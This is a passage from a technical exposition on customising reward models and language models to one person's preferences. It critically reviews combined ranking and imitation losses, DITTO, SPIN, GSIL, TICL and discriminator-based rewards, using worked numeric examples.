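Cheng and colleagues tried the combined loss on customised preferences. They took 13,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had ChatGPT answer each one in four roles: an experienced researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. They also kept the answer that came with each prompt, which an older OpenAI model had written. For each role, they ranked that role's answer above the other four. That gives four pairs per prompt, or 52,000 pairs per role, and they held back 5% for testing. They call the dataset DSP, for domain-specific preference.

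These pairs are made from demonstrations, without anyone comparing responses. Whether an answer is labelled preferred or rejected depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. For example, given a prompt for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", the poet's answer is "I love the poetry of raindrops on my window pane", while the manager and the researcher both love spending time with friends. The poet's sentence is the preferred response in training the poet's reward model and the rejected response in training the manager's.

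Ruth could copy this procedure with Tomas's help. If they had both answered the same 50 enquiries, each enquiry would give one comparison for her and the reverse comparison for him. But a reward model trained this way learns only what separates Ruth from Tomas, and Ruth cares about other things too. If both of them always check the date before replying, no pair shows that a wrong date is bad. The model could score perfectly on held-out pairs by detecting Tomas's apologies, and then give a high reward to a curt email with the wrong date. Only the general preferences in the model would count against such an email.

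Askell and colleagues had built pairs from demonstrations in another way. They took pairs of texts from Reddit, a discussion site, and replaced the worse text in each with one from a language model they had trained to imitate the better ones. Reward models trained first on these pairs did better on a test of common sense, and somewhat better at judging summaries, than those trained first on pairs written entirely by humans. Results on ethics questions were mixed. Askell and colleagues suspect that the pairs with model-written text had an unfair advantage, since the tests where results improved also contain text written by models.

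### The combined loss for one pair

Written out in full, the loss that Cheng and colleagues give for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \mu\left[\sum_{m} \log \pi(y_{w,m} \mid x, y_{w,<m}) + \sum_{n} \log \pi(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right]$$

The first term is the ranking loss. The bracket contains the log probabilities of every token in the prompt and the preferred response. The rejected response appears only in the ranking loss.

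Suppose the poet's reward model gives the raindrops sentence a score of 1.2 and the manager's sentence 0.4, so the ranking loss is 0.37. Suppose also that the preferred sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and that we ignore the prompt. Each token then adds 1.20 to the imitation loss, for a total of 12.0. With $\mu = 0.1$, the combined loss is 0.37 + 1.20 = 1.57, and most of it comes from imitation. If we average the token losses instead of summing them, the imitation loss is 1.20 and the combined loss is 0.37 + 0.12 = 0.49, most of which comes from ranking.

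The difference between the weighted sum and the weighted average grows with answer length. Answers in DSP average about 140 words, or roughly 190 tokens. At the same probabilities, the weighted sum would be 22.9, about 60 times the ranking loss, while the weighted average would still be 0.12. Loss values are only a rough guide to how much each term affects the model, but at a ratio of 60 to 1 the ranking loss would have very little influence.

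The formula in the paper is a sum. The paper's code repository, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, provides a setting for $\mu$, but its instructions don't specify a sum or an average. The results suggest an average, which is also the default in common training software. A weight of 0.1 lowered customised accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which would be surprising if imitation had dominated the ranking loss. Anyone who reuses 0.1 should first check which one the code uses, because the same weight would change training very differently in code that sums.

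The formula also shows why the imitation term can't teach the model to score. The imitation loss changes the next-token output and the network that both outputs share, but not the layer that produces the score. If Ruth supplied her six emails and no pairs, the scores might shift as the shared network changed, but nothing would train them to reflect her taste.

### What happened to the two kinds of accuracy

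Cheng and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained it as a general reward model on about 91,000 human comparisons, and then trained a separate copy for each role. They measured customised accuracy as the share of held-out role pairs that the model ranked correctly. For general accuracy, they used the geometric mean of its accuracy on two sets of human judgements, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

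The general stage made the largest difference, raising customised accuracy, averaged over the four roles, from 77.89% to 83.07%. Adding the imitation loss at the customised stage with $\mu = 0.1$ gave 82.90%. The table also gives general accuracy after customisation, averaged over the four roles from the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

| General stage | Customised stage | General accuracy before | General accuracy after | Customised accuracy |
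|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ranking loss | – | 51.5% | 77.89% |
| Ranking loss | Ranking loss | 72.8% | 72.0% | 83.07% |
| Ranking loss | Ranking + imitation, $\mu = 0.1$ | 72.8% | 72.1% | 82.90% |
| Ranking loss | Ranking + imitation, $\mu = 1$ | 72.8% | 72.4% | 78.94% |
| Ranking + imitation, $\mu = 0.1$ | Ranking loss | 72.2% | 71.8% | 81.95% |
| Ranking + imitation, $\mu = 1$ | Ranking loss | 71.5% | 70.7% | 81.69% |
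| Ranking loss, more data | Ranking loss | 72.9% | 72.4% | 82.16% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that $\mu = 0.1$ preserves general preferences significantly better with almost no drawback, citing accuracy curves from training. The final figures are much less impressive. Customisation with the ranking loss alone lowered general accuracy by only 0.8 points, so there was little to recover, and the imitation loss recovered less than 0.1. The spacing of the reported percentages suggests test sets of about 2,300 pairs each, in which 0.1 points is two or three pairs.

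Adding the imitation loss with a weight of 1 recovered about half of the lost general accuracy, but customised accuracy fell by 4 points. This trade-off may not be specific to imitation. If the extra term just interferes with the ranking loss, the model changes less overall, so it learns less about the role and forgets less of what it knew. Stopping training early might have had the same effect. Testing this would require stopping a model trained on the ranking loss alone at 79% customised accuracy and measuring its general accuracy, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

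More general data worked better than the imitation loss. In the last row of the table, the general stage used two further datasets, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, along with the human judgements. General accuracy after customisation was the same as with $\mu = 1$, and customised accuracy was 3 points higher. Adding an imitation loss with $\mu = 0.1$ to the extra data barely changed either accuracy.

### Imitation at an earlier stage

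Adding the imitation loss at the general stage lowered general accuracy from the outset. Cheng and colleagues say that these models then lost less general accuracy during customisation. The final figures support this for a weight of 0.1, where the drop was 0.4 points instead of 0.8, but not for a weight of 1, where it was again 0.8. Both models finished with lower general and customised accuracy than the model trained without any imitation loss.

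The imitation loss did help at this stage in the 2021 experiments, but those differed enough from these for both results to be right. Askell and colleagues used millions of pairs from websites, where shallow cues are a serious problem, and measured how well the model learned from a few hundred or a few thousand later pairs. Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 200,000 general pairs and then about 49,000 for each role. With so much customised data, a better starting point makes less difference.

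They also tried starting from Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned (SFT) to imitate 52,000 answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca reached 80.35% customised accuracy, almost 3 points below plain LLaMA, and lost general accuracy faster. The researchers think it had fitted those answers too closely.

With Alpaca as the base, adding an imitation loss at the customised stage helped preserve general preferences on one test set but not on another. A weight of 1 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements from 69.7% to 68.9%. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements about answers to questions, accuracy rose from 58% to 62%, compared with 64% before customisation.

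### When the customised preference contradicts the general one

The average over the four roles leaves out the hardest case in the paper, a reward model that Cheng and colleagues trained to prefer the fifth set of answers, which came with the prompts. An older model wrote those answers, so preferring them to ChatGPT's will often mean preferring the weaker answer. The GPT-4-LLM test shows the effect of this training because it contains answers by stronger and weaker models that GPT-4 graded for quality.

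The general reward model ranked 90.8% of these pairs correctly before customisation and 33.1% afterwards. Adding the imitation loss lowered accuracy further, to 30.1% with $\mu = 0.1$ and 23.7% with $\mu = 1$. With more data at the general stage, accuracy after customisation was still 78.5%, though that data included training pairs from the same source as the test.

The four professional roles show a milder form of the same pattern. Their average accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 85.4% with the ranking loss alone, a much larger drop than on the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. With the imitation loss, it was slightly lower, at about 85% for either weight.

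This makes sense because the loss trains the model only on the text of the customised response, never on general comparisons. If that text goes against a general preference, learning to predict it does nothing to preserve that preference. Likewise, learning to predict Ruth's emails might stop the reward model from relying on length alone, but it would not indicate which of the majority's preferences she shares. General comparisons can at least keep the majority's preferences in the model, and her own comparisons can then override the ones she rejects.

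The experiments give weak support to the claim that an imitation loss preserves general preferences, and much stronger support to the claim that it doesn't teach customised ones. The reward models learned about the roles from the ranking loss. On LLaMA, adding the imitation loss to the basic recipe at the customised stage never raised average customised accuracy, which fell as the loss's weight grew. Accuracy for the researcher role rose by 0.3 points at $\mu = 0.1$, but that is only a handful of test pairs.

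### How far the result reaches

The roles are caricatures. The talk-show host's prompt requires jokes, and the poet's requires beautiful language. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) reuses shortened versions of these prompts as written principles that steer a model while it generates text. This is reasonable because a sentence or two describes each role fully. Ruth's taste is harder to put into a sentence, and it differs less from Tomas's than a poet's does from a manager's.

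Some of the pairs are also arbitrary. In the "I love" example, nothing in the researcher's answer would make a scholar prefer it to the manager's. Even a perfect judge of the roles would get such pairs wrong half the time, so part of the gap between 83% and 100% is probably noise in the data.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for Ruth. Cheng and colleagues justify their method by saying that customised comparisons are scarce, yet they train on about 49,000 per role. Their results don't show what the imitation loss does with 50 pairs, where it might matter more. The measured forgetting may also depend on the learning rate. The paper gives $10^{-6}$ for both reward-training stages, while the commands in *Learning Customized Human Preferences* use $10^{-7}$ for the customised stage. A lower learning rate usually causes less forgetting, so a developer who uses a higher one could lose more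 than 0.8 points.

Direct evidence on the imitation loss in customised reward models still seems to rest on these two base models, which both date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. *PAFO* (2026) still uses the DSP dataset to test personalised reward models. It treats the five sets of answers as five types of user and pairs each user's preferred answer with one of the other four at random. This test has the same limitation as the original, because a model passes by recognising a style.

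Customisation is still necessary even though general reward models have improved. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests current general models on the preferences of individual users. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM model ranked between 66% and 75% of pairs correctly in different parts of the benchmark, while the 20-billion-parameter version ranked only between 63% and 67% correctly. Two newer Skywork models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, scored between 61% and 71%. Size made no consistent difference, so a larger base model would not obviously have changed Cheng and colleagues' finding about the need for a customised stage.

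*PersonaFeedback* (2025) protects general preferences through its choice of training data. It trains reward models with the ranking loss on a mixture of general comparisons about helpfulness and 10,000 personalised pairs, so the models continue to train on general preferences while they learn individual ones. This is similar to the extra general data that worked best for Cheng and colleagues, but they used that data only before the personalised training. The trained models scored between 69.6% and 74.0% on the paper's benchmark of personalised answers, where the smallest untrained models had scored close to chance.

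Another option is to customise a model temporarily. The 2026 experiments in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a paper on adapting reward models to individual users, include a baseline that takes three training steps on a user's past pairs, using the ranking loss alone. The model then scores the new pair, and the researchers restore its original weights before the next one. Forgetting can't build up from one use to the next, so an imitation loss has much less to preserve. Ruth's general reward model would stay intact, but a developer would still need pairs from her, and would have to keep them and repeat the training whenever she wanted drafts scored.

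## Turning a handful of demonstrations into comparisons

Training a reward model further on Ruth's taste requires pairs of better and worse answers, but Ruth has only six emails. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) creates these pairs by having a language model answer the prompts Ruth has already answered and treating each of its answers as worse than hers. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues introduced the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* and designed it for people with fewer than ten demonstrations.

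### A run of DITTO, step by step

A run begins with brief SFT on the demonstrations, which Shaikh and colleagues stop when the training loss nears 1.00. If that loss is an average over tokens, the model then gives a typical token of the demonstrations a probability of about 37%. With much more training, the model would memorise the emails, and its next drafts would be near copies of them. The SFT policy is both the starting point for the next stage and the reference model for the rest of the run.

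The policy then writes ten drafts for each of Ruth's prompts. Suppose one prompt is a pianist's request for an earlier rehearsal. Ruth's reply is two sentences long. The drafts are shorter than before SFT, but they still open by hoping the pianist is well. DITTO ranks Ruth's reply above all ten, and DPO raises its probability relative to theirs. Because training changes the policy, it writes ten new drafts for each prompt every ten steps. The published settings use 40 steps, so there are four rounds of drafts.

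In a single ranking across all rounds, the demonstrations are at the top, the newest drafts come next and the oldest drafts are at the bottom. Each training batch has about 24 pairs. In 70% of them a demonstration beats a current draft, in 20% a demonstration beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10% a newer draft beats an older one.

The pairs with earlier drafts are meant to keep the model from returning to phrases it has stopped using. If training used only current drafts, it would lower the probability of what the model writes now, but nothing would keep the earlier phrases from coming back. The pairs between rounds give training some way to distinguish better drafts from worse ones. Without them, training would lower the probability of everything except the demonstrations, and would treat a nearly right draft no better than a stiff one.

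Ranking newer drafts above older ones assumes that the policy improves in every round. The researchers found that it usually did, but they don't guarantee it.

### How many pairs seven demonstrations make

In the main experiments, each writer supplied seven demonstrations. With ten drafts per prompt and four rounds, that gives 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 pairs in which a demonstration beats a draft. Drafts from a later round can also beat drafts from an earlier one. Four rounds form six pairs of rounds, and each has 10 × 10 pairs of drafts per prompt, which adds 6 × 10 × 10 × 7 = 4,200 pairs.

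Training uses only a fraction of these pairs. Forty batches of 24 make 960 draws, of which about 860 include a demonstration if the proportions hold throughout. Each of the 280 pairs with a demonstration is therefore drawn about three times on average, while the remaining draws cover roughly 2% of the 4,200 pairs without one.

Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of DITTO's advantage over SFT to its using far more data. This is true only if the model's own drafts count as data, because the person still wrote just seven of the texts. The pairs contain no new information about Ruth, but they show the model's habits. SFT makes Ruth's wording more probable without singling out the phrases that the model overuses. DITTO singles out such a phrase when it compares a draft that opens with "I hope this email finds you well" to an email that doesn't.

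### The derivation from online imitation learning

In online imitation learning, a learner repeatedly compares its current behaviour with an expert's and uses the difference to improve. Shaikh and colleagues write this as a search for a reward, in which the policy is always the best one for the reward under consideration:

$$\min_{r}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r)$$

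$J$ is the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Its best policy has the exact form given earlier, so the implicit reward can replace $r$, which removes the inner search and leaves the DPO loss. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the pairs come from $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$, a dataset that changes as the policy does.

The derivation ranks policies by their average reward, while the algorithm ranks individual texts. Suppose that, by Ruth's own taste, her emails would score 1.0 on average and the drafts 0.6. Some drafts will still score higher than some emails, but DITTO will label those drafts as losers. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the loss on individual pairs is never smaller than the loss computed from average rewards, so reducing the loss on pairs also limits the loss on averages.

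### Doing better than the demonstrator

A method that only copies Ruth can at best write as well as she does. Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which DITTO's policy $\hat\pi$ earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations. It follows from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

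The policy outperforms the demonstrator when the right-hand side is larger than the demonstrations' average reward. Suppose $J(\pi^*)$ is 1.0, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and Ruth's emails have an average reward of 1.1. A policy with a divergence of 6 from the best policy and 10 from the reference model earns 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is more than Ruth's average. If its divergence from the reference model were 2, it would earn 0.8.

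The researchers describe this as a guarantee, but the condition is the conclusion rearranged, so a developer can't use it to predict whether DITTO will surpass anyone. Checking it requires knowing Ruth's true reward, and a developer who knew that could measure directly which texts score higher.

It also conflicts with the assumption behind the labels. The derivation defines the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, so nothing can beat the demonstrator on average, although a small sample of their writing might fall below their usual standard. DITTO can therefore improve on Ruth only to the extent that she falls short of this ideal.

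It could still happen if the model learns a trend. Suppose the drafts shrink from 120 words to 70 over the rounds, and Ruth's replies are 30 words long. A policy that learns "shorter is better" may go on to write ten-word replies. We can't tell from Ruth's emails whether she would love these or think them rude. If such a reply appears among the drafts, DITTO labels it worse than hers without her input.

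### Twenty authors and sixteen email writers

The main benchmark used ten students, who had written emails and essays on controversial topics, and ten journalists. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for each writer. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a real one by the writer and chose the closer match. A method's win rate is averaged over its comparisons with the other methods, so it depends partly on how weak they are.

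In a second study, 16 people each wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, and could edit a GPT-4 draft or ignore it. They then chose between emails themselves on two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email. "Few-shot" means putting the demonstrations in the prompt without any training, and "zero-shot" means giving only the task.

| Method | Student writing | News articles | 16-person study |
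|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT, Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| Few-shot, Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Few-shot, GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Participant's own prompt, GPT-4 | – | – | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot, GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

On the benchmark, DITTO's lead was statistically significant except against few-shot GPT-4 on student writing. DITTO also performed more consistently across writers than SFT. Among the students, SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, and DITTO's from 58% to 82%. This consistency may matter more than the average win rate to someone who will train only one model, on their own emails.

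The judge is a weakness of the benchmark. When GPT-4 had to tell one student's text from another's on the same topic, it was right 82% of the time. It was also judging resemblance rather than preference, and an email can sound like Ruth without being one she would send.

The 16-person study is better evidence because the participants chose what they preferred. They made 320 choices, and each method appeared in 128. DITTO won 88, compared with 71 for SFT and 66 for few-shot GPT-4. The researchers report that DITTO's lead over every other method was significant. But participants compared DITTO directly with SFT only 32 times, and many of them were doctoral students recruited on Twitter.

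Prompts in which participants tried to describe their taste did slightly worse than prompts containing the same participants' demonstrations. Most participants were used to writing prompts, so inexperience was probably not the problem. Participants who started from GPT-4's drafts often changed nearly half the text, which suggests that their demonstrations were more than light corrections.

### Which parts of the method matter

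Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time and measured win rates on the student writing.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| Without pairs between rounds | 68.1% |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 63.6% |
| All drafts sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Fresh drafts add about 13 points. As the policy improves, the drafts it wrote at the start become easy to tell from Ruth's emails, and it learns little from comparing the two. The 4,200 pairs that compare drafts from different rounds are by far the most numerous, but they add only 2 points. In a related test, going from one round to two made the results slightly worse, so the assumption that newer drafts are better was probably wrong at that stage. Four rounds still gave results 31.5% better than one in relative terms, but results got worse again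 after more than six.

Each further demonstration also helped less. Compared with one demonstration, three raised the win rate by 11.9% in relative terms and seven by 15.4%. Ruth's six emails are therefore probably close to the most DITTO can use, at least if they resemble each other. A language model rated how cohesive each writer's demonstrations were, and the ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. With only 20 writers, that correlation could be due to chance, but it makes sense because six refusals define a style of refusing better than six emails of different kinds would.

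The starting model has to follow instructions already. When the researchers applied SFT and few-shot prompting to the base version of Mistral, which had not been trained to follow instructions, these methods won only about 10% of contests with DITTO. A handful of emails is not enough to teach a model both how to answer a request and how Ruth would answer it.

### Why self-play for large datasets suits six emails badly

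SPIN routinely updates the reference model, the change that hurt DITTO most. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN as a game in which the new policy learns to tell demonstrations from the old policy's answers, then becomes the opponent for the next round.

If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, one round changes the policy to

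$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the demonstrator's distribution and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\alpha$. Suppose Ruth writes a terse reply 80% of the time and the model 40%. With $\lambda = 1$, one round takes the model straight to 80%. With $\lambda = 2$, it goes to 62%, then 72%, then 76%. Chen and colleagues prove that training can settle only where the policy matches the demonstrator. They accept that this puts a ceiling on what the model can achieve.

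With 50,000 demonstrations, matching the data is a good target. SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the same source, and raised its average on six public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Further epochs of SFT added less than a point. SPIN did about as well as DPO on 62,000 comparisons graded by GPT-4. But OpenAI's models wrote the demonstrations and the benchmarks measured general ability, so the experiment didn't test anyone's personal taste.

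A policy that perfectly fits six emails only reproduces those emails. SPIN measures each round's change from the policy that the previous round produced, so nothing limits the total change. DITTO always measures change from the SFT policy, which keeps the trained policy closer to it. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the drop to 45.8%. SPIN's results fit that explanation, since it did worse than plain SFT on both kinds of text with seven demonstrations per writer.

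### When the demonstrations themselves become less probable

SPIN and DITTO share a loss that depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the demonstration and the draft. Training can widen that gap by raising the demonstration's reward, or by lowering both rewards as long as the draft's falls further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, observed both rewards falling in SPIN. The demonstrations' reward fell below zero, which means the model was less likely to write them after training than before.

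Their alternative, generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), judges each text separately. Let $f$ be the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a text has become. The version with a logistic loss minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \sigma(f+\gamma)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{samples}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(f+\gamma)\big)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ adjusts the weight of the demonstrations. This is the loss of a classifier that labels texts as demonstrations or samples, with the policy itself acting as the classifier. Xiao and colleagues derive it from the KL divergence in the opposite direction to SFT's, which heavily penalises a policy for writing what the demonstrator wouldn't.

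Suppose a demonstration has $f = -1$ and a draft has $f = -5$. The gap is 4, so SPIN's loss is 0.02 and training has almost nothing to correct. With $\gamma = 0$, GSIL's loss is 1.32. Nearly all of this loss comes from the demonstration, so training raises the demonstration's probability.

In tests on a large general dataset, GSIL beat SPIN by 3.2 points on school mathematics and 4.9 on coding. The researchers suggest that keeping the probability of the demonstrations high matters most when there is one right answer. On another dataset, of chatbot dialogues, GPT-4 preferred GSIL's answers over the demonstrations about 60% of the time. This is some evidence that a policy can outperform its demonstrator. But a language model had written those demonstrations, and GPT-4 judged by general standards, so the result doesn't show that a model could write Ruth's emails better than she does.

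For personal writing, the choice of loss may matter less. Shaikh and colleagues found that it had little effect on DITTO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried four alternatives to DPO for generating product reviews in a user's style, and none was consistently better. But DITTO's loss does not prevent the fall that Xiao and colleagues saw, so Ruth's developer should check that her emails are more probable after training than before. This takes one pass over six short texts.

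### Getting a score out of the tuned policy

DITTO's experiments evaluate the texts that the policy writes. A customised preference model also has to score texts from elsewhere, such as two replies that Ruth's assistant has drafted. The log ratio provides a score, but what it measures depends on the denominator. DITTO's reference model is the SFT policy, which has already learned some of Ruth's taste, so dividing by its probabilities scores only what the later stage added. Dividing by the original model's probabilities also includes what SFT learned.

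*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) uses such a score during training. It starts with a model tuned to one user, samples several answers to each prompt from the general model, and keeps the one with the lowest implicit reward as the losing half of a pair for DPO. It also uses the implicit reward to steer the model while it writes. Good output from the model would suggest that the score is useful, but a direct test would check whether the score predicts which of two unfamiliar drafts the user picks.

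### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

The test mentioned earlier compared demonstrations directly with pairwise comparisons, and DPO needed more than 500 comparisons to match four demonstrations. One of the researchers wrote the four demonstrations, which were emails, and also labelled all 500 pairs. Two of the emails announced an ice-cream social to lab colleagues, one of them spelling it "EYE SCREAM", and the other two told students that there would be no seminar.

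The test clearly shows that choosing the better of two formal announcements 500 times doesn't reveal that the person wants a joke, because Mistral would hardly ever write "EYE SCREAM" unprompted. Ruth's emails are closer to what a model writes by default, so it should learn more about her from comparisons.

The result is much weaker evidence of how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. It comes from one person with an unusual style, who wrote the demonstrations and so knew what the model was supposed to produce. The win rates are based on 20 pairs of outputs, so if two methods were equally good, one could easily win anywhere from 6 to 14 of them.

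The methods also differed in how they got their training pairs. DITTO sampled fresh drafts as the policy improved, while DPO used pairs collected beforehand. In the tests on student writing, fresh drafts alone accounted for 13 points. A fairer comparison would have the person label new pairs from the improved policy after every round. That might take far fewer than 500 labels, because the later pairs would be close to what the person wants. The test supports starting from demonstrations, but it doesn't show that comparisons are a poor use of Ruth's time once the drafts sound roughly like her.

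### What a model forgets when it learns one person

Tuning a model to one person's writing can damage its other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that tuned models often refused to write programs and replied that they had no idea how. Tuning a model to one randomly chosen student's writing reduced the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved at the first attempt from 31% to 13%.

Their remedy relies on having trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model. For each request, they first give the general model the demonstrations and use its output to determine whether the task calls for the specialised model. With this switch, the HumanEval score returned to 31%.

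Programming problems are an easy test for the switch because they look nothing like student essays. Ruth would have trouble with requests that resemble her emails but need other skills. If she asks for a message to the accountant explaining a discrepancy in the ticket receipts, the switch will probably choose her adapter because the request is for an email. The adapted model, which may have forgotten some arithmetic, would then do the calculation. It may also have forgotten general preferences such as accuracy, which her emails need too.

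Forgetting is less of a problem if a developer only wants to score Ruth's drafts. The original model can write the drafts, a general reward model can check them for mistakes, and the tuned policy only has to score how closely each one resembles what she would send.

### Later comparisons with newer models

With DITTO, training a model on seven demonstrations takes about 15 minutes on one powerful graphics processor, while few-shot prompting needs no training. DITTO also requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't provide. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with DITTO, applies DITTO's idea to prompts.

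The TICL method begins with a prompt containing some of the person's texts. The model drafts an answer to a task the person has already done, compares the draft with the person's own text and explains how the style differs. TICL then adds the draft to the prompt as a bad example, along with the explanation. It repeats this over all the tasks several times and keeps the prompt that does best on a few texts held back for checking.

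Cho and colleagues used the same two collections of writing, again with seven training texts per person. They chose the 20 writers whose style the judge, GPT-4o, could recognise most reliably. The judge compared each method's texts with DITTO's and with the writer's own texts.

| Method | Against DITTO: students | Against DITTO: news | Against the writer: students | Against the writer: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
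| DITTO, Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| TICL, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Few-shot, Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL, Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Few-shot prompting of GPT-4 had lost to DITTO, but a year later, few-shot prompting of Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO easily on both news and student writing. The news results may overstate Claude's ability. Even with none of the journalist's work in its prompt, Claude beat DITTO more than half the time, and the researchers suspect that the articles were in its training data. The student results don't show that pattern.

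These figures compare a small tuned model with much larger prompted ones, so we can't tell from them which method is better on the same model. DITTO has the advantage on small models. When Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models kept imitating the bad examples in the prompt. Tuning is therefore the better choice for a developer with a small open model, while prompting is the better first step for one with access to a large model. The best prompts for one model also didn't suit another, so a developer who changes models has to find new prompts.

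Evidence from professional writers suggests that tuning can still help large models. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers with degrees in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations to those of prompted models. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, such readers chose its passages about 74% of the time for faithfulness to style and 58% for quality.

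An author's complete works are very different from six emails. The amount an author had written made little difference to the results, but even the smallest output was a body of published books. Both this study and Cho's used models from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A test comparing DITTO on a current model with prompting that same model would be more useful to Ruth than any of these comparisons.

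### When the model's draft is the better one

Better models also weaken the assumption that the person's text beats every draft. In the comparison with real authors, the judge found DITTO's text closer to the student's style than the student's own text 25% of the time. If training drafts did as well, the judge would consider a quarter of the labels wrong. With Claude 3 Sonnet and TICL, the figure was slightly over half, so labelling the human text as the winner would be wrong more often than right.

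These rates measure resemblance rather than preference, so they are only a guide. Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked about quality, and readers again chose the tuned model's passages more often than a trained writer's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning. The human writers in these studies were imitating somebody else, which is harder than writing as oneself, but the results still show that a text isn't better just because a person wrote it.

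Wrong labels have two effects. If Ruth would prefer her own email to a draft 75% of the time, the right gap between their scores is 1.10. DITTO labels her email as better 100% of the time, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. Wrong labels can also train the model away from what she prefers. She admires refusals that are both brief and warm but rarely manages to write one. If one of the ten drafts is both, DITTO still marks it as worse than her plain refusal and makes such replies less likely.

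TICL has a partial safeguard. Before adding a draft to the prompt as a bad example, the model checks whether the draft is as good as the person's text, and leaves it out if so. The check depends on the model's judgement of quality, which may differ from Ruth's.

A developer can also be selective about the drafts. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* keeps the answer least like the user, because it is the most likely to be correctly labelled as worse, but a model learns less from such easy pairs. *CARD* (2026) instead pairs the user's text with an answer from a model tuned to a group of similar users. This isolates what is particular to the person, but makes it more likely that they would have liked the other answer just as much. DITTO moves from easy pairs to hard ones during a training run, so its later comparisons are more informative but less reliably labelled.

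The safest check is to show Ruth some of the drafts from the last round. There are only 60, ten for each of six prompts, so in a few minutes she could strike out any she would have been happy to send. Those drafts could become demonstrations of the warm refusals she can't write herself.

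## Learning a reward by telling demonstrations from model responses

Ruth's sent folder may hold a couple of thousand replies, far more than DITTO was designed for. With that many demonstrations, a developer can train a separate model to score drafts instead of taking the score from a tuned policy's probabilities. The usual choice is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that Ruth, rather than the language model, wrote a reply. The developer treats a high probability as a high reward. This classifier can score any text, including drafts from models whose token probabilities aren't available. If it is simple enough, the developer can also inspect what it rewards.

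### What the best discriminator measures

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that Ruth answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the policy's probability of the same reply, and let $D$ be the discriminator's output. With equal numbers of demonstrations and drafts, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\big]$$

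A single reply contributes $\mu\log D + \pi\log(1-D)$ to this sum. The contribution is largest where its slope, $\mu/D - \pi/(1-D)$, is zero, which gives

$$D^* = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\pi} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \frac{\mu}{\pi}$$

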